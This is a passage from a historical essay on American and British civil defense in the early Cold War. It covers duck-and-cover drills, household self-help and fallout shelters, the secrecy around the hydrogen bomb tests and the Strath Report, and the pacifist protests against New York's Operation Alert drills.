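Most of the ridicule, however, seems to date from the 1980s. Another of Wellerstein's readers searched a database of digitized books for "duck and cover" and found a small rise in mentions in the 1950s and far more from the 1980s onward. *The Atomic Cafe* (1982), a documentary made from old films and newsreels, includes the scene of Tony and his bicycle. American Heritage's *Duck and Cover* praises the documentary for showing such clips without narration, but Wellerstein objects that this takes them out of context. Bunk's *'The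 Teacher Would Suddenly Yell "Drop!"'* quotes the historian Spencer Weart, who says that regular classroom screenings of the documentary taught many people to see the drills as "a strange aberration". Both historians think the training made sense against the few, relatively small bombs of the early 1950s. Audiences in 1982 watched the documentary with much larger weapons in mind.

"Duck and cover" has become shorthand for useless official advice. In 2003, when the US government recommended duct tape and plastic sheeting as protection against terrorist attacks, headlines read "Duct and Cover".

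Critics of active-shooter drills now compare them to duck and cover, arguing that adults are again frightening children instead of removing the danger. Almost 96 percent of American public schools held lockdown drills in 2021–22, and some drills have included pellet guns and fake blood, according to the University of Michigan's *Seeking a better alternative to active shooter drills*. Duck and cover is weak evidence that such drills harm children, because nobody measured its effects on them. It also differed from today's most realistic drills because the FCDA tried to keep frightening images away from children.

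Wellerstein grew up in Stockton, California, where a gunman killed five children at an elementary school in 1989. Afterward, the city's elementary schools taught pupils to hit the ground when they heard three long whistle blasts. Wellerstein remembers drills like these as boring or a welcome break from lessons, much like fire drills. Weart replied that the atomic drills were nothing like fire drills, because children expected to survive a fire and go home.

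## Why was survival made the household's own job?

A school could move its pupils into a corridor, but at night and on weekends their safety depended on what their parents had done at home. American officials mostly wanted households to have this responsibility, a principle they called self-help. People would rescue, feed and shelter themselves as far as they could before federal help arrived.

The idea was older than the FCDA. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, a dissertation on citizenship in the nuclear age, finds it in two military studies of the late 1940s, chiefly a 1948 report by a Defense Department planning office under Russell Hopley. In Hopley's plan, people who could not help themselves would turn to their community, which would turn to nearby towns or the state, and to the federal government last. This was realistic for the first hours after an explosion, when nobody else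 would be there. But officials saw early that local help would not always be enough. Shields Warren of the Atomic Energy Commission told a congressional committee in February 1950 that planning state by state would lead to "very serious trouble", because a bomb on a city like Washington would need several states to respond together.

### Money and the fear of military rule

Self-help appealed to Congress because it was cheap. Paul Larsen, who ran civil defense planning for the National Security Resources Board, told legislators in March 1950 that he hoped the country would not bankrupt its democracy in trying to preserve it. Chester Holifield, a California congressman, later tried to return responsibility to the federal government with a bill for at least $20 billion of public shelters. The Federal Civil Defense Administration began to support a national shelter system at about the same time,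 but still called its plan "subsidized self-help". Eisenhower rejected the subsidy and kept only the self-help. His 1958 policy urged property owners to provide fallout protection on their own premises.

Americans also disliked the idea of soldiers running civilian life. Hopley had wanted to place civil defense under the military establishment, though with civilian staff. The broadcaster Walter Winchell warned of a military dictatorship, and a writer in the *New York Times* objected that such an office would have enormous wartime power "over the lives of us all". In March 1949 Truman gave the planning to a civilian board instead. Members of Congress still worried that any federal agency might gain too much power in a war, and Robey argues that self-help reassured them by keeping central authority weak.

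This explains why Washington did not take charge, but not why so much of the work was left to families rather than to states and towns.

### McEnaney's argument

Laura McEnaney's *Civil Defense Begins at Home* (2000) gives the best-known answer, which is that planners responded to a dispute over whether the state or citizens should pay for home defense by choosing to "popularize and privatize" it. Families would become something like paramilitary units, alert to subversion inside the home and able to withstand an attack from outside. If she is right, the worry about militarism had an odd result, because the country refused to put soldiers in charge of civil defense but then asked civilians to do soldiers' chores, such as storing rations and fortifying the basement.

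Robey disputes the word "privatize" and prefers "localization", because federal officials wanted states and towns to pay for most programs and were wary of private organizations that took too much initiative. Her term suits the law that created the FCDA, which left most of the work to state and local governments, but McEnaney's "privatize" better suits the years after 1958, when officials addressed homeowners directly. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a CBS audience that governments had parts to play but that, most importantly, each individual was responsible for preparing himself and his family. Kenneth Rose's *A New Age Dawning*, the opening chapter of a history of the fallout shelter, makes this seem less callous by showing that every level of government had declined to pay over the previous decade.

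Much of the household's civil defense work fell to women. According to The Awl's *Atomic Moms*, Katherine Howard, who handled the FCDA's relations with women's groups under Eisenhower, gave them four tasks: learn about the different forms of warfare, teach the rest of the household, keep the children calm, and prepare the shelter. Her successor, Jean Wood Fuller, told an audience in Georgia in 1954 to make a game of it for the children. In May 1955 Fuller crouched in a trench in Nevada, less than two miles from an atomic test, and reported that women could stand the shock as well as men.

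Fuller's biggest campaign was Grandma's Pantry, which began in 1955 and asked every family to keep a week's food at home. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Civil Defense All Purpose Survival Crackers* explains that the name came from the idea that Grandma was always ready for unexpected company. One slogan said she "always had plenty for everyone". By 1961 the government was more explicit about whose job it was to prepare. A Department of Agriculture food guide, quoted in Atlas Obscura's *What Would You Eat in a Cold War Fallout Shelter?*, placed the responsibility "directly on the individual citizen and family".

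The effect of all this on women's lives is harder to judge. McEnaney puts the number of formal civil defense volunteers at about four million, but the agencies did not record how many were women. She suspects that many more people stocked a few supplies or taped an instruction card inside a kitchen cabinet.

The CBS series "Retrospect", which featured a studio shelter and a family of ten from Topeka, extended the household's job into the weeks after the attack. Oakes notes that the series depicted life after a nuclear war as largely private and centered on the home. The series treated fallout as household dust, and in most homes of 1960 a job that looked like housework would have gone to the wife. The self-reliant family still counted on the city for clean water.

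Businesses had their own reasons to favor leaving survival to households. Every family that built a shelter would have to buy materials, and after 1958 companies and trade associations with an interest in civil defense paid for the official films.

### Families without a basement

The families in the films owned their homes. Oakes cites a government survey that put home ownership at 53 percent of families in 1960, so the campaign had little to offer almost half the country's families. The census that year gave a higher figure, about 62 percent of households, but only about 38 percent of nonwhite households owned their homes. Tenants worried that landlords would ignore the advice, or follow it and raise the rent.

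Families had to pay for their own shelters. In 1959 the federal government estimated that a basic four-person shelter would cost $105 to $115 if the family built it and $225 if a contractor did. The *Buffalo Evening News* checked local prices and found that the figures were $185 and about $750. A more comfortable "rumpus room" shelter, designed by the American Institute of Decorators, would have cost $2,500, about a fifth of the value of the median American home. One parent asked New York's governor what a family should do if it had to choose between a shelter and sending a son to college.

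Protection also cost most where the danger was greatest. An engineer in New York State pointed out that people in Jamaica, Queens, would need a hardened and sealed shelter, while a much cheaper one would be enough in the countryside. Another letter writer asked whether poor districts were "less worth 'saving'". Robey finds that neither federal nor state programs seriously considered differences of income or race, although the NAACP had been challenging civil defense planning since the early 1950s. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained to Kennedy that shelters would save Republicans and sacrifice Democrats, because Democrats lived in the cities.

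Even a well-equipped family might not be at home when the sirens sounded. On a weekday, parents and children were usually scattered among offices, schools and shops, although the films showed them taking cover together. Eisenhower said in 1961 that if he were in a shelter without his family he "would just walk out".

### What the government built for itself

In 1959 the governor of North Carolina put a fallout shelter in his official residence for less than $300. Several other governors did the same, partly to show that they would do what they were asking of voters. The federal government built more expensive shelters for itself, including the underground site for the executive branch and a bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury resort in West Virginia. The public learned of the Greenbrier bunker from the *Washington Post* in 1992. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House,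 said he had visited the resort half a dozen times and never mentioned the bunker to anybody.

Garrison argues that civil defense served partly to hide the enormous cost of protecting the political elite. The government did keep its bunkers secret, but that doesn't show that anyone designed the household campaign as a cover, and a country at war does need a legislature. The bunkers do more to weaken the claim that cost kept the government from protecting the public. The government paid to give a few thousand officials protection that it considered too expensive for everyone else, and because the bunkers were secret, almost no voter could object.

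### The boom of 1961

On July 25, 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening Western access to Berlin, Kennedy told some 50 million viewers that he hoped to let every citizen know what steps he could take "without delay to protect his family". Walter Karp describes what followed in his American Heritage article *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d*. Civil defense offices handed out 22 million copies of *The Family Fallout Shelter*, a manual left over from the Eisenhower administration. Federal housing officials announced that shelters would qualify for insured home-improvement loans. In September, *Life* printed a letter from Kennedy alongside plans for building shelters and the claim that shelters could save 97 out of 100 Americans. The magazine's cover showed a man in a $21.95 plastic "fallout suit", which would have stopped very little radiation.

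The shelter industry grew quickly, from about 40 manufacturers in July to 120 with government approval two months later, plus hundreds without it. A prefabricated model cost around $2,000. The House Committee on Government Operations warned the public about fly-by-night builders and useless gadgets. A woman in Dallas paid $2,500 for a steel shelter whose roof fell in during the first heavy rain of autumn, and by then the contractor had left town. One civil defense official inspected 30 home shelters and found that 27 fell below the minimum standard.

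Some towns could not build home shelters even if they wanted to. Elk Grove Village, Illinois, was enthusiastic about the idea in August, but its crawl spaces were too low to live in and its water table was too high for digging. Three months later it had no home shelters.

### Guns at the shelter door

A family shelter holds a fixed amount of food and air, so its owner has to decide who comes in. In August 1961, Time's *Gun Thy Neighbor?* reported on owners who had already decided to keep others out, including a Chicago man who planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch. In Riverside County, California, a civil defense official told a meeting that 150,000 refugees from Los Angeles might flee to the small town of Beaumont, and that every survival kit should include a pistol. Other people avoided the problem by building in secret. Eleanor Roosevelt thought Americans should build shelters if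 their government asked them to, but she wrote in her October 4 column (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1961) that she was disturbed by a father who was hiding his shelter from the neighbors.

L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit who had taught ethics at Georgetown University, tried to settle the matter in the magazine *America* on September 30. McHugh (1961) argued that the Christian right of self-defense covers what a person needs to stay alive, including a shelter in a nuclear attack. He held that loving a neighbor as oneself was heroic but not a duty. An owner whose shelter was full could therefore use force against someone trying to break in, and letting him in would be "misguided charity".

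The reaction was furious. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called shooting neighbors "utterly immoral", and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder. Billy Graham and Thomas Merton also objected. Much of this criticism missed McHugh's question, which was what a person may do once the bombs are falling and the shelter is full. Dun was attacking the policy of telling people to save themselves first, which left them to defend their shelters with guns. One can accept McHugh's answer and still agree with Dun about the policy. A crowded public shelter would also have to turn people away, but the decision would not fall to a father protecting his own children's air supply.

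Robert Kennedy joked that the government could station McHugh with a machine gun at every shelter, according to America (2023). The historian Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that McHugh's essay made the President reconsider backyard shelters and favor space in public buildings. The essay may have contributed to that change, but the administration was already requesting money for public space before it appeared. Congress paid only for space in existing buildings. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that Congress did not authorize subsidies for shelters in new buildings or the construction of new public shelters.

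### How many families built one?

Estimates of the number of home shelters differ widely. Karp counts about 1,500 when Kennedy took office in January 1961, while History News Network's *Three Cheers for the Suburbs at a Time of Terror* cites a federal agency's estimate of a million at the end of 1960. A 1961 University of Michigan survey helps to choose between them, as only 6 of the 1,474 people questioned had built a fallout shelter.

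The United States had roughly 53 million households. If a million of them had shelters, the survey should have found about 28, and if only 1,500 did, it would probably have found none. It found six, which suggests a total of about 200,000, though a count that small could easily be off by half. Some families may also have built shelters during that year, or called a tidied-up cellar a shelter. On any of these figures, at least 98 percent of households had no shelter.

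Karp thinks the moral argument ended the shelter boom, because millions of people concluded that private shelters were indefensible. Contractors did hear customers say they felt ashamed, and Rose counts moral unease among the main reasons people rejected shelters. But Robey cautions that historians have sometimes mistaken a dispute in the press for public opinion. People were also reluctant before the dispute began. In a 1960 Gallup poll, 61 percent said they would not pay $500 for a family shelter, while 71 percent said they would support a law requiring communities to build public ones. People seem to have objected more to the cost than to shelters themselves.

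### Countries that built shelters for everyone

A rich democracy could require shelters by law, as Switzerland did for new buildings in 1963. Swiss owners who do not build one now pay toward public shelters, and the country has about nine million shelter places, roughly one for each resident. Finland also requires owners of larger buildings to include shelters. Private owners therefore bore much of the cost in these countries too, but the law compelled them, and it covered tenants as well as homeowners. Spreading the work over decades of new construction also avoided the huge single appropriation that Congress kept refusing.

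The comparison with Switzerland and Finland supports McEnaney, because it makes voluntary self-help look like a political choice rather than one forced on Washington by cost. But the comparison is limited. Both countries were neutral, and their planners could hope to face mainly fallout and stray attacks, whereas American cities were prime targets. Both also had conscription, so their citizens were used to compulsory defense duties.

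Americans resisted proposals to make shelters compulsory. In 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, proposed requiring every property owner in the state to build one. He met so much opposition that he dropped the plan the following March. The legislature later voted $100 million for shelters in schools, and parents and teachers attacked that too. The 71 percent who favored a public shelter law in 1960 may have liked the idea more than they would have liked an actual law.

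Since 2024 several European governments have revived the household booklet. That November Sweden began mailing *In Case of Crisis or War* to more than five million homes, asking people to prepare to manage for a week. Norway sent out similar advice, and in March 2025 the European Commission recommended supplies for 72 hours. The advice may remind readers of McEnaney of Grandma's Pantry, but Sweden also has public shelters for about seven million people, and its booklet tells readers to locate the nearest one. The Dutch government, which began sending its own booklet to every household in late 2025, no longer has a public shelter system, so a Dutch family's position is closer to that of an American family in 1961.

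Even there, governments ask less of households than American civil defense did when it left families to provide their own protection. The European booklets deal largely with power cuts, cyberattacks and interrupted supplies, and a family with a few days' water can wait for the waterworks to start up again.

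## How much were people told about the hydrogen bomb?

Families left to protect themselves needed to know what danger they faced. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, but more than two years passed before the government told the public how far away the fallout from such a bomb could kill. Officials argued about disclosure for most of that time, and those who favored it had different reasons.

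### The secret test of 1952

In 1950 President Truman forbade the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built and tested nuclear weapons, to discuss the hydrogen bomb. Before the test of a hydrogen device called Mike, the National Security Council decided that the Commission would not comment on the test. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons and vaporized a Pacific island.

News of the Ivy Mike test leaked within hours, according to *The Ivy MIKE leak* (Wellerstein, 2012). A *Time* reporter telephoned the Commission to ask whether the H-bomb had just gone off, and *Life* asked the Pentagon the same question. The Commission's chairman asked the FBI to find the source of the leak. After a week or two of newspaper stories, the Commission admitted only that the tests had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research", a phrase it had already used about an earlier test series.

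The Soviet Union was almost certain to detect an explosion of that size, but knowing the exact time and place might have helped Soviet scientists work out the design from the debris. The test also came just before a presidential election, and Dwight Eisenhower, who won it, was relieved that the Commission had kept quiet. Wellerstein adds that being vague about the test spared the government criticism from its allies and hid the fact that the Mike device, which weighed over 50 tons, was not yet a usable weapon. None of these reasons was fear of public panic. Wellerstein doubts that the secrecy achieved much and thinks it damaged the Commission, because newspapers blamed it for a silence that the NSC and two presidents had imposed.

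### Why the Oppenheimer panel wanted candor

Truman appointed a panel on arms policy chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The panel finished its work in January 1953, as Truman was leaving office. It warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have "enough" bombs to destroy American civilization, no matter how many more the United States had. Oppenheimer later wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth in any deep strategic sense. The panel thought that neither the government nor the public had grasped this, and that the danger was "not of hysteria but of complacency".

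Oppenheimer argued for openness on democratic grounds. He wrote that "we do not operate well" when only a few people know the important facts, "in secrecy and in fear". According to johnw's blog post *Project Solarium I*, Oppenheimer made his case to the National Security Council in May 1953, saying that the problems were very hard and that many minds would do better with them than a few. He also thought openness might make Soviet leaders readier to negotiate, and he assured Eisenhower that it would not require giving away technical secrets.

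Other officials wanted candor because they thought it would win support. The historian Ira Chernus emphasizes in *Candor And Korea* that the panel wanted the government free to change its policies quickly and to raise taxes, which required a public that understood the danger. A committee that reviewed the panel's report for the NSC recommended "an affirmative policy of candor" for much the same purpose. It also wanted people to learn that the atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons", because accepting this would leave the government freer to use it. This resembles Oakes's conventionalization argument, except that the committee wanted people to accept the bomb's use, not just believe they could survive it.

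### How Operation Candor became Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower approved the idea, and C. D. Jackson, a former Time-Life executive who advised him on psychological strategy, began drafting a speech to launch what officials called Operation Candor. A press report of the time, *Operation Candor*, describes a plan for seven major speeches. In the first, due in early October 1953, the President was to reveal secret information about American and Soviet atomic strength.

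Eisenhower complained that the drafts of the Operation Candor speech contained nothing but a mortal Soviet attack and a mortal American reply, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end". He did not want to "scare the country to death". The blogger johnw, in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, asks whether the gloom came from the drafting or from the situation itself. It probably came from the situation, since Oppenheimer himself believed that any meaningful defense would one day become impossible. But Eisenhower had a point about persuasion, since the drafts described the threat without telling people what they could do about it.

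Lewis Strauss, a supporter of Eisenhower's who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that July, opposed the operation. He objected that the word "candor" implied, correctly, that the government had not been candid before. The draft that Eisenhower received before an NSC meeting on July 22 promised "plain speaking" instead. James Lambie, who headed the project, told Eisenhower's chief of staff that "candidness is a mere tool" and that the operation was mainly inspirational.

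Eisenhower found his message of hope in August 1953, the month the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device. He suggested to Strauss that countries contribute atomic material to an international pool for peaceful uses, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*. The proposal became the center of his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on December 8.

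The speech was still partly candid. Eisenhower told the world that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions, and that no amount of spending on defense could guarantee absolute safety for any nation's cities. But he did not give the size of either stockpile, and the planned series of seven speeches did not follow. He also said nothing to prepare people for fallout, which his own weapons scientists would soon badly underestimate.

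### Bravo and the press conference

Before the Pacific tests of 1954, the administration announced only that they would take place. The Bravo test on March 1 yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. Americans did not begin evacuating the people of Rongelap and Utirik until two days later.

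The fallout also covered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, 14 miles outside the official "danger area". The US Navy had drawn this area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. The world learned what had happened through the sick crew, who reached port on March 14, rather than through an announcement from Washington.

At a press conference with Eisenhower on March 31, Strauss described fallout to the public. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) calls his account "generally misleading". Strauss wrongly said the boat had been inside the danger area. The government also blamed a shift in the wind for the contamination, but an official study in 2013 attributed it to the explosion, which had thrown up a vast amount of coral. But when asked about the bomb's power, Strauss gave the frank and frightening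 answer that it could be large enough "to take out a city".

Officials continued to control the news. In July a Food and Drug Administration official reported that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan. The State Department decided for the time being not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

In one 1954 study, government analysts laid Bravo's fallout pattern over a map of the northeastern United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). The Commission prepared a public statement on fallout but held it back. Strauss, who had opposed Operation Candor, now favored disclosure. He told Eisenhower that the best answer to public alarm was "to put the full facts forward with frankness". But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to finish negotiations with the NATO allies first, and Strauss agreed to wait.

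In a letter to Strauss, Val Peterson (1955), the head of the FCDA, complained that the decision not to publish left state and local officials without "any planning base for protective measures", while newspapers printed their own estimates of the size of the danger zone. The Commission's report came almost a year after Bravo, and in the meantime cities were planning evacuations without knowing which reception towns might lie under the fallout. No attack came, so the mistake caused no deaths, but the cities had to redo their plans.

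### What the Commission disclosed in 1955

The Commission published its report on February 15, 1955. Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, introduced it with a summary of his own. Bravo had contaminated a cigar-shaped area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. Across about 7,000 square miles of it, slightly less than the land area of New Jersey, people's survival might have depended on leaving quickly or taking shelter. The report gave doses in roentgens, the usual unit at the time, for someone who stayed outdoors for the first 36 hours:

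| Distance downwind | Dose over 36 hours | Lives seriously threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 2,300 (highest reading outside Bikini) | Nearly everyone |
| 160 miles | About 500 | About half |
| 190 miles | About 300 | 5 to 10 percent |
| 220 miles or more | Not given | Deaths unlikely |

It also estimated how much protection a building would give. The ground floor of a wooden house would halve the radiation, an average basement would cut it to a tenth, and an old-fashioned cyclone cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to one five-thousandth. Applied to the worst reading in the table, these figures give:

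- 1,150 roentgens on the ground floor, which would still kill almost everyone
- 230 in the basement, enough to make people sick but not to kill most of them
- less than half a roentgen in the cellar

People would have received more radiation after the first 36 hours, so the basement figure is a little optimistic. Even so, state and local officials finally had numbers they could plan with, which showed that shelter could save a great many people outside the blast area.

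The Commission softened the news. It called its casualty figures "extreme estimates" because they assumed that people would do nothing to protect themselves. That description was reasonable for a population with warning and basements, but less so for one where few families had prepared. The Commission also told Americans that all the nuclear tests so far had exposed them, on average, to about a tenth of a roentgen, as much radiation as one chest X-ray. A national average does not show how much radiation the people nearest the tests received. Later research put the *Lucky Dragon* crew's dose at 290 roentgens, or 2,900 chest X-rays by the Commission's measure.

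The report never mentions the fishing crew. It discusses the casualties Bravo would have caused if the contaminated area "had been populated", and adds that "of course, there were no people in this zone". This may be true of the deadliest strip, which crossed the northern part of Rongelap Atoll, but people lived in the south of the atoll. The report gives a reading of 150 roentgens from farther south without saying that anyone was exposed there. Newspapers had covered the fishermen for months, so leaving them out could not hide the accident, but it made fallout seem as if it had not yet hurt anyone.

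The Commission also left out Bravo's yield, calling it only a "very large" device. Without that figure, a local planner could not estimate how much smaller the fallout area from a smaller bomb might be. In its report, the Commission did not disclose that the explosion had been far bigger than its designers intended, and it repeated the story about the wind. It also used the tests to justify testing, pointing out that without them the country would have remained ignorant of fallout and more vulnerable to it.

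In a draft titled *Suggested Foreword by Admiral Strauss for AEC Basic Statement*, Strauss claimed that government policy was to give people "maximum knowledge" of the dangers of nuclear war. The published statement offered only the information "which can be made public at this time".

Strauss made a larger claim in March 1959, when he gave the White House press secretary material to answer charges that the Commission had withheld fallout data. He said that he and Eisenhower had disclosed everything they knew in March 1954, and that in February 1955 the Commission had released everything it had learned since. What he had told reporters about the boat contradicts the claim about March 1954. The 1955 report was also incomplete, though it gave the public the main facts about how far fallout could spread. Strauss's letter to Eisenhower shows that the government had evaluated information ready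 and withheld it for diplomatic reasons.

### Coventry refuses

News of the *Lucky Dragon* reached Britain in March 1954. On April 5 Coventry City Council voted to disband its civil defense committee because there was "no protection against the H-bomb". This was illegal because the 1948 Act and its regulations required the council to organize and train volunteers. It was also surprising, since according to Matthew Grant no local authority in Britain was closer to meeting its recruitment target. The decision drew attention around the world because German bombers had destroyed much of the city in 1940.

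*No Protection against the H-bomb* covers the controversy. Coventry council's Labour leader, Sidney Stringer, received 212 letters of support, many from people who thought the city's history had earned it the right to speak. The *Daily Herald* at first agreed that nobody should "delude people that they have protection". Most newspapers were hostile. Some accused the councillors of betraying the spirit of the Blitz or helping Moscow, and a columnist asked whether the H stood for "hydrogen or hysteria". A civil defense volunteer from Southampton objected that neighboring towns would have to look after Coventry if war came.

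In private, ministers accepted part of the council's argument. In a Cabinet discussion during the affair, they admitted that "no structural precautions" could protect against a direct hit, and that civil defense would be useful only outside the blast area. In public, the government repeated that civil defense was important. It was reluctant to release more information about the weapons because it feared that a fully informed public would side with the disarmament campaigners. It also pressed the BBC not to broadcast alarming programs about them.

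On May 30 the government held a civil defense exercise in Coventry anyway. In the scenario, a bomber heading for Birmingham released its hydrogen bomb too early, and the blast damaged every building in Coventry to some degree. Councillors and other protesters used loudspeakers to tell the crowd that there was no defense, and scuffles broke out with the volunteers.

Both sides were arguing mainly about blast. A bomb on Birmingham, less than 20 miles away, could have covered Coventry in fallout if the wind blew from the west, as it often does in England. Cellars and thick walls would have helped a great deal against fallout, so the council was wrong to say that nothing could protect people. But it could not have known this in April 1954, because the Americans had not yet published how far fallout spread or what doses it delivered. Secrecy may therefore have deprived supporters of civil defense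 of their best argument when they most needed one.

### The Strath Report

Over the following winter William Strath, the civil servant whom ministers had asked to study fallout, worked out what a hydrogen bomb attack would do to Britain. His group finished its report in March 1955, but the government kept it secret until 2002. British Online Archives quotes it at length from the Cabinet's files. Strath assumed that ten bombs of 10 megatons each would fall on the main population centers without warning. He estimated that 12 million people would die and 4 million more would be seriously injured, together nearly a third of the population.

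According to Strath, fallout from each bomb would create a region of great danger stretching 100 to 200 miles, and almost no part of the country would be free from risk. A rough check using the American figures supports this. If each bomb contaminated 7,000 square miles as badly as Bravo did, ten would cover 70,000 square miles, about three quarters of the United Kingdom. The real share would have been smaller, because Bravo was 50 percent more powerful than Strath's bombs, some of the fallout patterns would have overlapped, and some of the dust would have landed in the sea.

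Strath saw a case for evacuating the cities before a crisis became acute, but he feared that an early official evacuation would set off an uncontrollable unofficial one. The government could not afford adequate shelters for everybody, so the burden would fall on industry, institutions and private householders. People would have to stay for a week or so in a covered trench or a refuge room, with their own food and water. In the worst areas "the household would become the unit of survival", and civil control might collapse for a time. Strath thought it impossible to forecast how the nation would react.

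Senior officials endorsed the report. Norman Brook, who chaired the Home Defence Committee, summarized their views for ministers on March 25. In *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, Brook (1955) recommended dropping all preparations that would be useful only in a war without hydrogen bombs. He also advised the government not to "impress the public with the dangers" until it could tell them what protection was available, and to release more information only where defense planning required it.

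Brook's rule would have told people about the threat only alongside effective ways to protect themselves. But the government had just concluded that it could not pay for adequate protection, so a rule meant to delay disclosure could easily postpone it indefinitely. The rule also conflicted with Strath's shelter plan, because householders expected to dig trenches and store a week's supplies at their own expense would need to know why.

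### What the British public heard

The British government's *Statement on Defence*, published in February 1955, announced that Britain would make its own hydrogen bomb and described some of the effects of such weapons. Officials later issued a pamphlet for the general public, *The Hydrogen Bomb*. In March 1958 an MP asked the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, whether he would publish the government's studies of a thermonuclear attack. In a written answer (Hansard, 1958), Butler referred him to these two publications and to the training material for volunteers. He said the studies showed that, although the destruction would be unprecedented, "much could be done to mitigate" the effects of an attack.

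That was defensible, since shelter would save many people from fallout, but it gave little idea of what Strath had found. Butler mentioned neither the 12 million deaths nor Strath's grave doubt that the country could fight on after an all-out attack.

The government had been blunter the year before, when its 1957 defense white paper admitted that there was no way to protect the British people adequately against a nuclear attack. In 1954, newspapers had called Coventry's councillors defeatist for saying much the same thing. By 1957, ministers had a reason to be frank, because they had to justify cutting civil defense and relying on deterrence. Like Eisenhower's advisers in 1953, they disclosed a frightening fact when it helped them argue for a policy.

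### Did disclosure bring support or despair?

Oppenheimer's panel expected the public to back the government if it was well informed, while British ministers expected an informed public to back disarmament. Evidence from Britain in 1954 partly supports both expectations. A Gallup poll in March found that 88 percent of people had heard of the Bravo explosion and 74 percent favored an agreement to ban the atom bomb. A petition against the hydrogen bomb collected more than a million signatures by the end of the year. But in April, 62 percent said they would disapprove if their own council disbanded its civil defense corps, and 25 percent said they would approve. About half thought the new bomb made war less likely.

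Most people in Britain wanted both disarmament and civil defense. Coventry's position was closer to despair, and a quarter of the public held a similar view, a large minority given that nearly every newspaper and politician condemned it. The volunteer corps shrank after 1954, but the government was also cutting its budget, so the decline does not show that knowing about the bomb discouraged people from volunteering.

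In the United States, newspaper editorials on the February 1955 report generally predicted that it would stimulate civil defense, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One Washington paper was less sure, and said people were apathetic because nobody had offered them a convincing alternative to a paralyzing prospect. A year later, Eisenhower's panel found few Americans taking part in civil defense, which suggests that the Washington paper was closer to being right.

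None of this shows clearly how people would have responded to candor, because neither government tried it. The public learned about the hydrogen bomb from a leak, an accident at sea and a report that arrived almost a year late, so people were reacting to the secrecy as well as to the facts. In a passage that johnw quotes, Oppenheimer wrote that every responsible group with whom he had discussed the arms race candidly came away with "a great sense of anxiety and somberness". He still thought the public should be told the facts, because people who did not know them could not help decide what to do.

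## Why did people refuse to take cover in Operation Alert, and did they end it?

By the summer of 1955, Americans could compare the official figures on fallout with what civil defense officials were asking them to do. On June 15, during that year's Operation Alert, officials asked New Yorkers to take cover for ten minutes in a drill that simulated a hydrogen bomb killing almost three million of the city's residents. Twenty-eight people gathered in a park and refused to take cover. In 1961 about 2,000 people did the same, and the government never held the exercise again.

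### How the exercise worked

Planners wrote a scenario for each Operation Alert months ahead. In 1955 they began with a list of 92 "critical target cities". According to Oakes, they named 50 targets in advance and held back seven more as surprises, so every other city on the list had to prepare too. A news report from the week before, *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), gives a total of 49, including the seven surprises. The scenario included 6.5 million injured in addition to the 8.2 million simulated deaths.

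About 15,000 federal employees, including President Eisenhower and his Cabinet, left Washington for 31 undisclosed sites. Over three days they worked on the problems they would expect in the first month of a war. Congress and the Supreme Court stayed in Washington.

The White House's press center, called NEWPOINT, was in an office building in Richmond, Virginia. The scenario gave officials a good excuse to control the news. In a real attack the government's Washington offices would be gone and reporters could not visit the relocation sites, so reporters had to work from Richmond. There the President's press secretary gave them official releases and pooled broadcasts from the sites. Officials consulted network executives, who also wanted Eisenhower to speak live from his emergency headquarters. Oakes points out that the exercise could succeed only if the public saw it as a success.

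In New York's drill, an imaginary bomb equal to five million tons of TNT fell on a street corner in Brooklyn. The sirens sounded at 2:05 p.m., and people hurried into subway stations and buildings. At Yankee Stadium, the game stopped for ten minutes and about 20,000 fans stayed in their seats. The city's civil defense director called the drill "a complete success as far as public reaction goes".

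In 1956 the planners tried to be more realistic. The exercise lasted seven days, and in its scenario 97 hydrogen bombs fell on 52 cities, with more on air bases and smaller places. The casualty estimates now included fallout. Local officials learned exactly where the bombs would fall only when the exercise began, but they could count on at least 100 minutes' warning. In Canton, Ohio, a hospital moved its staff, supplies and 270 volunteers playing patients, including Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts, to a field hospital 20 miles away in under 90 minutes. The plan had allowed two hours, which could have been longer than the warning, and sick people would have been harder to move than the volunteers.

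### The New York law and the first arrests

Pacifists in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia also stayed outside in June 1955, and officials there ignored them. New York could use its Defense Emergency Act, which made it a misdemeanor to disobey an official order about "the conduct of civilians" or the movement of pedestrians and traffic, punishable by up to a year in prison, a $500 fine, or both. The text in the New York State Senate's *Violations and penalties* (1951) comes from an act of 1951, though PBS's *Operation Alert* dates the law to 1955.

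Ammon Hennacy, a Christian anarchist, read about the coming drill in a newspaper. He recalls in *How We Defeated Compulsory Air Raid Drills in New York City* that he telephoned Dorothy Day, who edited the paper of the Catholic Worker, a movement that fed and housed the poor. They brought in the War Resisters League and other pacifist groups, and on the day of the drill, 28 people sat down on benches in City Hall Park. As soon as the sirens sounded, civil defense officials arrested them, along with Rocco Parilli, a shoeshine man who had stopped for a drink of water. Parilli's name came first on the complaint, so the case became *People v. Parilli*.

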